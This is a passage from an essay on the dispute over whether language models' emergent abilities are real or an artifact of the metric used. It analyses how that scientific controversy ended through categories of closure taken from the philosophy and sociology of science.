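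Neither side had direct evidence about abrupt changes inside a model, because both had studied only outputs. Wei and colleagues' phase transition therefore remains unproven for GPT-3 and PaLM, and so does the mirage paper's denial of fundamental changes. Baherwani and colleagues' small models show only that such changes can happen. (Krakauer and colleagues would drop the word "abruptly" from the question, and ask only whether the network had reorganized itself in a way that allows a simpler description.)

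A model's behavior and its internals can also change at different times. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, illustrate this with grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples early but learns to solve new ones only after much more training. Researchers studying grokking in clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, identified the circuit that the trained network used to solve new problems. They then checked earlier checkpoints and found that the circuit had grown gradually while the score on new problems stayed low. The score jumped once the circuit dominated and the network had discarded its memorized answers. In some other experiments, the internal change was abrupt and came before the behavior improved.

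The answer may also depend on which internal quantity researchers measure. Riedl and Rosas predict that during grokking, the balance of information in a network will shift abruptly from redundancy to synergy when the score jumps. They would count a gradual shift as evidence against their prediction. If they are right, one internal measure of grokking would change suddenly and another gradually, much as GPT-3's arithmetic improved suddenly when scored by exact string match and gradually when scored by edit distance.

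Internal measures have the same weakness as smooth metrics picked after a jump. As Barez and colleagues explain, researchers usually derive internal measures from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This makes them hard to use for forecasting an ability that no model has yet shown.

### How recent reference works describe the dispute

Barez and colleagues published a review of research on the inner workings of AI models in November 2026. In a box headed "Is Emergence a Metric Artefact?", they write that metric choice "does explain some reported cases" but not all. As evidence for the exceptions, they cite sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. They leave open which changes in behavior reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

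The box presents the evidence fairly, but it presents the position of Schaeffer and colleagues less fairly. It says they consider the abilities reported in 2022 to be artifacts, omitting the qualification "some", which they had added by December 2023. The review and the final version of the mirage paper therefore differ less on this point than the box suggests. Some of the evidence in the box also comes from single training runs rather than comparisons between models of different sizes.

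The text around the box is closer to the 2022 view. In it, Barez and colleagues write that performance on many tasks can change abruptly with scale or training. They warn that tests of intermediate checkpoints therefore offer limited assurance about the finished model.

In the deep learning text of July 2026, Zhao writes that metric choice or task mixtures "partly" explain many jumps. This wording allows for several causes of the same jump, whereas Barez and colleagues sort the jumps into those that the metric explains and those that it doesn't. Zhao's view better fits the LaMDA tasks where the loss curve itself bent. Neither text estimates what share of the reported jumps metric choice explains, and no experiment has measured it.

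Zhao calls the metric the "first diagnostic" for any claim of emergence. Zhao says researchers should also separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompt, remove solved examples and look for internal measures that change before the score does. Zhao accepts an ability as "mechanistically emergent" only if it depends on a mechanism that differs in kind from the one in smaller models, and asks for experiments that remove or restore that mechanism. By this standard, surviving a change of metric is necessary but not enough to prove emergence.

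Van Duijn and colleagues give students less of the dispute's history in their book on agentic models, dated October 2026. They define emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly, then write that the suddenness "has been contested". That wording is neutral, but their explanation comes entirely from the mirage paper. They write that the underlying metrics follow a "smooth, predictable" power law, and the section omits the later evidence of thresholds under smooth metrics. They also combine smoothness and predictability, which Schaeffer and colleagues had separated in their own 2024 study.

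The March 2026 slides for a Stanford reading group on the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues answer "no" to the question "Is this real?", but the last slide, headed "Should we care?", adds caveats. It questions whether the abilities people care about depend smoothly on the probability of each token, and says that "some benchmarks really matter", which was Wei's defense of exact match. It also says that sudden transitions are common in mathematics. For example, if one draws random connections between points, groups in which every point connects to every other appear abruptly as the connections become more likely. The slide also notes that the whole argument assumes an underlying scaling law.

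The qualified claim, that changing the metric removes some apparent emergence, also appears in papers on other subjects. Steele and Katz (2026) discuss emergence briefly as background in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*. They write that "some apparent emergences disappear with continuous metrics" and describe the debate as ongoing. Krakauer and colleagues had likewise written that a change of metric smooths "some" of the capabilities.

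*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives governments a more cautious statement to work from. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which countries commissioned after a summit at Bletchley in England. A passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* states that how and why models acquire new capabilities "is often difficult to predict, even for developers". Such unpredictability could exist even if every ability grew smoothly, without sharp jumps.

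The same passage describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Even if forecasters knew exactly when a score would rise, they would still have to work out what the model could do outside the test.

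## What kind of ending this was

Most reference works of 2026 agree that metric choice explains some of the reported jumps and not others. Researchers might have settled on that wording because evidence persuaded them, they compromised, or they no longer cared enough to argue. Philosophers and sociologists have studied how scientific controversies end, and their categories help distinguish these possibilities.

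### Lists of endings

*Scientific controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, 1987) collects essays on four public disputes: whether the supposed cancer drug Laetrile worked, whether homosexuality was a disease, how safe workplaces had to be, and whether nuclear power was worth using. All four involved facts, but ethics, money and politics shaped them too.

The opening chapter, Beauchamp's *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), distinguishes five senses of "closure". The table shortens the editors' definitions, which Dascal reprints in *Epistemology, Controversies, and Pragmatics*. The last column adds what a historian would expect to find in each case.

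| Type of closure | Definition in brief | What a historian would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Someone reaches a correct position, which makes opposing views incorrect | People change their minds after particular results or arguments |
| Consensus | People agree that one position is best, but not because of sound argument, a procedure or negotiation | Agreement spreads without new evidence to explain it |
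| Procedure | A formal process ends the discussion | A vote, verdict or ruling |
| Natural death | Interest fades | Fewer publications, and objections that nobody answers |
| Negotiation | The parties accept a settlement that someone arranged intentionally and that is morally unobjectionable | Offers, and concessions in return for other concessions |

Beauchamp asked whether ethical theory could settle moral problems. He based a policy for settling them on the fifth sense in the editors' list, negotiation, and presented it as a stipulation rather than a description of how people use the word.

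Another contributor, the philosopher Ernan McMullin, used three categories. Participants resolve a controversy when they agree on its merits by ordinary scientific standards, and abandon it when they lose interest. McMullin kept the word "closure" for cases in which something other than the merits ends the argument, such as the authority of the state or a participant's laziness. (This is narrower than the usual sense, which covers any ending.)

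Dascal objected that both lists neglect a common kind of ending, in which the parties never fully agree but still learn something. They may modify their positions until both sides can accept them, or only come to understand their differences. Even a clear victory can differ from what the winner first argued. Geologists accepted continental drift about sixty years after Alfred Wegener proposed it, but in a substantially different form and because of evidence from magnetism in ancient rocks. Wegener had relied heavily on similar fossils from separate continents. George Gaylord Simpson, an opponent who changed his mind, wrote in 1971 that the fossil evidence was still scanty.

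### The bicycle tire

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) added two more ways for a controversy to end. In rhetorical closure, a supposedly decisive experiment or argument convinces the wider community, although specialists know its weaknesses. Their example is a dispute that began in 1967, when the physicist Robert Dicke claimed that the Sun was wider at its equator than from pole to pole. That shape could have explained part of an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and Einstein's theory of gravity would then have lost one of its main successes. Henry Hill then published measurements that contradicted Dicke's. People cited Hill's result whenever the subject came up, and nobody explored the possible flaws in his experiment.

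Closure by redefinition happens when people accept something as the answer to a different problem from the one it was meant to solve. Dunlop and others promoted the air-filled bicycle tire as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists on high-wheeled bicycles did not think vibration was a problem, most engineers considered the tire a monstrosity, and the public found it ugly. Spectators laughed when it first appeared on a race track, but it outpaced every rival, and soon no serious racer would use anything else.

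The sporting cyclists and the public had accepted the tire because it was fast, without changing their minds about vibration. Pinch and Bijker point out that this outcome was not inevitable. Someone could have objected that speed is not a bicycle's most important quality, or that a race track is a poor test of everyday riding.

### Whether anyone negotiated

Both sides had made concessions by the end of 2023. Schaeffer and colleagues had narrowed their claim to some of the reported abilities, and Wei had accepted that some jumps disappear under another metric. Later authors used wording that neither side needs to reject. This matches one of the endings Dascal describes, "modified positions acceptable to the contenders".

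Negotiation in Beauchamp's sense also requires someone to arrange the settlement, and nobody did. Wei replied on his own website, and the Stanford team revised a conference paper without saying why. Both thanked Tatsunori Hashimoto for discussions, which shows that they had a contact in common but not that they bargained. Neither side made its concessions in return for anything. Wei and colleagues had warned about exact string match in 2022, before the mirage paper existed.

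Learning and bargaining can both bring people's views closer together, but only learning depends on the evidence. Suppose one researcher thinks metric choice explains 90 percent of jumps and another thinks 10 percent. They examine a random sample of 100 jumps and find that the metric explains 80 of them. If they learn from the sample, both should end up near 80 percent, whereas splitting the difference would put them at 50 percent whatever the sample contained.

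Nobody has examined such a sample. The shared wording is vague enough for a diplomatic compromise, since "some" would be true whether metric choice explained 5 of the 137 abilities on Wei's list or 130. That vagueness is the best evidence for calling the outcome a negotiation, but it is weak evidence, because people also write "some" when they don't know the number.

What looks like the start of a real negotiation over a metric came in November 2026, with the proposal to limit AI by perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own figures in support of it, although they would help competitors see where the company stood. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in return. (Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was also the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling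 laws.)

Kaplan offered to work on shared measures but objected to a limit based on loss, arguing among other things that companies could easily game it. The mirage dispute involved no negotiation like this one, in which two parties exchanged information and stated terms because they wanted an agreement that would bind them both.

### Metrics and values

"Negotiation" would describe this ending better if the choice of metric were a matter of values, because evidence alone can't settle what people should want. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that it partly is when they wrote, in the final version of the mirage paper, that the best metric "arguably depends on human preferences".

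The table shows an invented example in which two models each solve 100 addition problems with four-digit answers.

| Model | Exactly right | The other answers | Exact string match | Average wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 with all four digits wrong | 60% | 1.6 |
| B | 50 | 50 with one digit wrong | 50% | 0.5 |

A company that puts the answers straight onto invoices would prefer model A, which gets 40 invoices wrong instead of 50. A company that pays clerks to correct each wrong digit would prefer model B, which leaves them 50 digits to fix instead of 160. The two companies could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which model is better at addition.

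Choosing a metric therefore involves a value judgment, because someone has to decide which errors matter. Once they have decided, whether a metric serves that purpose is a question of fact. Much of the mirage dispute was also about questions of fact, such as whether LaMDA's loss curve bends or whether a forecast comes true.

Whether people's preferences have thresholds is also a factual question, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study that had measured this. A researcher could show people answers with one, two or three wrong digits and ask how much each is worth. If everyone valued all the wrong answers at zero, Wei's defense of exact match would be stronger, at least for arithmetic. That still wouldn't be a reason for forecasters to use exact match, because they need a score that improves before the answers become useful.

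Researchers with different values also don't have to compromise on a metric, because they can score the same outputs both ways and publish both curves. Regulators often can't do this. A legal limit on benzene in factory air, one of the subjects in Engelhardt and Caplan's book, has to be a single number even if workers and owners weigh health and cost differently. An agreed limit on perplexity would likewise need one metric and one text to measure it on. Because choosing a metric involves a value judgment, people have a reason to disagree about the word "ability", but they have to negotiate only when they must act on a single score.

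### Learning from evidence

The strongest alternative to calling this ending a negotiation is the view that researchers simply learned which cases each side was right about. Du and colleagues found thresholds that counted against the claim that metric choice explains every jump, and van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts were evidence against the claim that no measurement of small models can predict a jump. On this view, both claims failed for ordinary scientific reasons, and words such as "negotiation" make the process sound more political than it was.

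Schaeffer's later work supports this view. In 2024 he changed his position on smooth metrics after finding that the Brier score did not make multiple-choice results predictable.

The timing fits Beauchamp's category less well. The largest change in the mirage paper came between May and December 2023, before Du and colleagues published their thresholds and before the experiments with many seeds. The category covers good arguments as well as new data, and Wei's objections were already public. But Schaeffer and colleagues didn't explain the revision, so it is unclear whether those objections caused it.

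An ending by sound argument also requires that someone has reached a correct position. Researchers have done this for the two sweeping claims, concluding correctly that both are false, but not for most of the abilities on Wei's list. A reader who wants to know whether a particular PaLM result from 2022 was a mirage will usually find no answer.

Consensus in Beauchamp's sense partly explains how the qualified wording spread. Papers on other subjects repeat it as background, probably without re-examining the evidence. But this kind of consensus requires rejecting some view as incorrect, and saying that metric choice explains "some" jumps rules out only the claims that it explains all of them or none.

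### An award and a famous result

No formal procedure ended the dispute. In one of the cases in Engelhardt and Caplan's book, the American Psychiatric Association held a referendum on homosexuality, but machine learning has no body that could hold such a vote. The closest thing was the NeurIPS award in December 2023, but a prize committee judges a paper's quality without ruling on the question it addresses. Even a ruling might not have ended the dispute. Dascal notes that the dispute over whether living things can arise from nonliving matter continued for many years after the French Academy decided in Louis Pasteur's favor in 1862.

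Rhetorical closure better describes the public side of the dispute. The paper won a prize, headlines in 2023 and 2024 called emergent abilities a mirage, and some people outside the research dispute cited the paper as if it had settled the matter.

Among specialists, the mirage paper had the opposite effect to Hill's measurement of the Sun. Researchers looked for its weak points and ran experiments on them. They questioned edit distance, the assumption of independent errors, the Brier scores and the small number of models. In Pinch and Bijker's account, rhetorical closure depends on nobody examining a claim in this way.

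### Whether people lost interest

Wei and colleagues' plots addressed the practical question of what developers in 2022 would get from training a larger model of the same kind. That question matters less now. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

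*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that first appeared at 10²⁴ operations would need only about 5 × 10²¹ three years later. Any compute threshold would therefore be out of date soon after it was measured.

New training methods can also improve models without changing their size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress on a combined index of AI ability accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were on the rise and developers were focusing more on reinforcement learning. The 2022 definition of emergence compares smaller models with larger ones, so it doesn't cover abilities that come from a new method. This is a good reason to think the dispute faded because its subject became less important.

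That can't be the whole explanation, because researchers have kept publishing on sudden abilities. In 2026 they produced new forecasting methods, experiments on attention patterns and a revised survey. Scale also remains relevant, since Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Interest in loss has even grown. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's published figures for 13 models, all measured on the same text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If some ability will appear once this loss has fallen by another 0.1, developers have less than eight months to prepare at the new rate, compared with about four and a half years at the old one. Knowing which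 abilities appear at which loss is therefore more urgent than in 2022.

Researchers have largely abandoned the original list. Google and DeepMind kept most of the models on it private, and later experiments mostly used other models. Ruan and colleagues returned to four of the tasks, but with newer models. Much as with Simpson's fossils, researchers moved on to better evidence from elsewhere and left the first puzzles unsolved.

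### A different question

In 2023 the two sides were arguing about whether the jumps were real. Forecasting then gave them a test they both already cared about, as the race track had done for cyclists in the dispute over the air tire. Schaeffer's team took up forecasting in 2024, alongside researchers who had never doubted the jumps, and nobody had to admit being wrong about the mirage first.

Zhao's textbook makes a related change to the definition of emergence, requiring a claim of emergence to specify a series of models, a distribution of test problems and a metric. Without these, it doesn't make sense to ask whether a sharp change is real or comes from the measurement. GPT-3's performance on addition can therefore jump under exact string match and improve smoothly under edit distance without contradiction. The question of whether language models have emergent abilities becomes many smaller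 questions, each about a particular task, metric and model family, which researchers can answer by experiment.

Pinch and Bijker found no close equivalent of closure by redefinition in their solar physics case, though they thought it was related to the way scientists sometimes ignore a problem or move on. They suggested that redefinition may work better in technology, where more groups have a stake in the result. Language models are a technology with many such groups, and forecasting is useful to all of them. A developer looks at a scaling curve to decide whether to pay for a training run, a safety researcher looks for warning of a dangerous ability, and a theorist wants to know how networks learn.

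The comparison with the tire has limits. Speed and vibration are different problems, whereas the 2022 definition of emergence included both unpredictability and sharpness from the start. Researchers kept studying unpredictability and paid less attention to sharpness. The tire also won its races, but smooth metrics alone did not produce the longest successful forecast from near-zero scores. That forecast depended on hints and kept the all-or-nothing score.

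One might also object to the new test because successful forecasts on questions with known answers may be poor evidence about abilities for which no one has an answer key. The cyclists could have objected to their test in the same way, since a fast lap is poor evidence of a bicycle's comfort on a bad road.

### Whether the dispute ended at all

Some recent authors still write as if the dispute hasn't ended. Steele and Katz call the debate ongoing, van Duijn and colleagues write that the suddenness of emergent abilities "has been contested", and Barez and colleagues leave open which jumps reflect real changes inside a model. Disagreement has arguably even increased, since both sides used the same definition in 2023 and there are now several. For example, OthelloGPT's internal picture of the board might count as emergent for Krakauer and colleagues but not under the 2022 definition.

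Some of these statements are better evidence of a live dispute than others. The passage by van Duijn and colleagues cites only the 2022 and 2023 papers, so it shows that people once disagreed, not that they still do. The open question in Barez and colleagues' review is better evidence because it concerns something researchers are studying now. But it is about mechanisms, and neither side had direct evidence about those in 2023. The definitions mostly serve different purposes, and people can use a word differently without disagreeing about any fact.

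A controversy can also end for some groups and continue for others. Pinch and Bijker claimed closure only for the sporting cyclists and the public, and treated the engineers' acceptance of the tire separately.

### Which label fits which part

Since no single label covers the whole dispute, the table classifies its parts separately and gives an example of what might change each classification.

| Part of the dispute | Best label | What might change it |
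|---|---|---|
| Does metric choice explain every jump, or none? | Sound argument | A serious flaw in the rescoring of GPT-3 or in the later experiments with smooth metrics |
| Which abilities on the 2022 list were mirages? | Abandonment | Release of the old models or their full outputs |
| Are sudden rises in scores real and important? | Redefinition, as a question about forecasting | Repeated failure of forecasts on abilities that matter |
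| Should the public believe in emergent abilities? | Partial rhetorical closure, in favor of the mirage claim | A new model with an obvious and unexpected ability |
| Do large models change abruptly inside? | Still open | Repeated training runs of large models, with their internal changes measured |

Redefinition best describes how the dispute ended among researchers as a whole. Sound arguments defeated the sweeping claims, but few people had defended those claims for long. The mirage paper dropped its strongest wording within eight months, and Wei and colleagues had never claimed that metrics explain nothing. Most of the work since then has gone into forecasting and mechanisms.

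The positions came closer as each side separately modified its claims, partly in response to arguments and results. No one arranged a settlement, so "negotiation" is the wrong word. That word would suit the talks about perplexity limits if companies reach an agreement.
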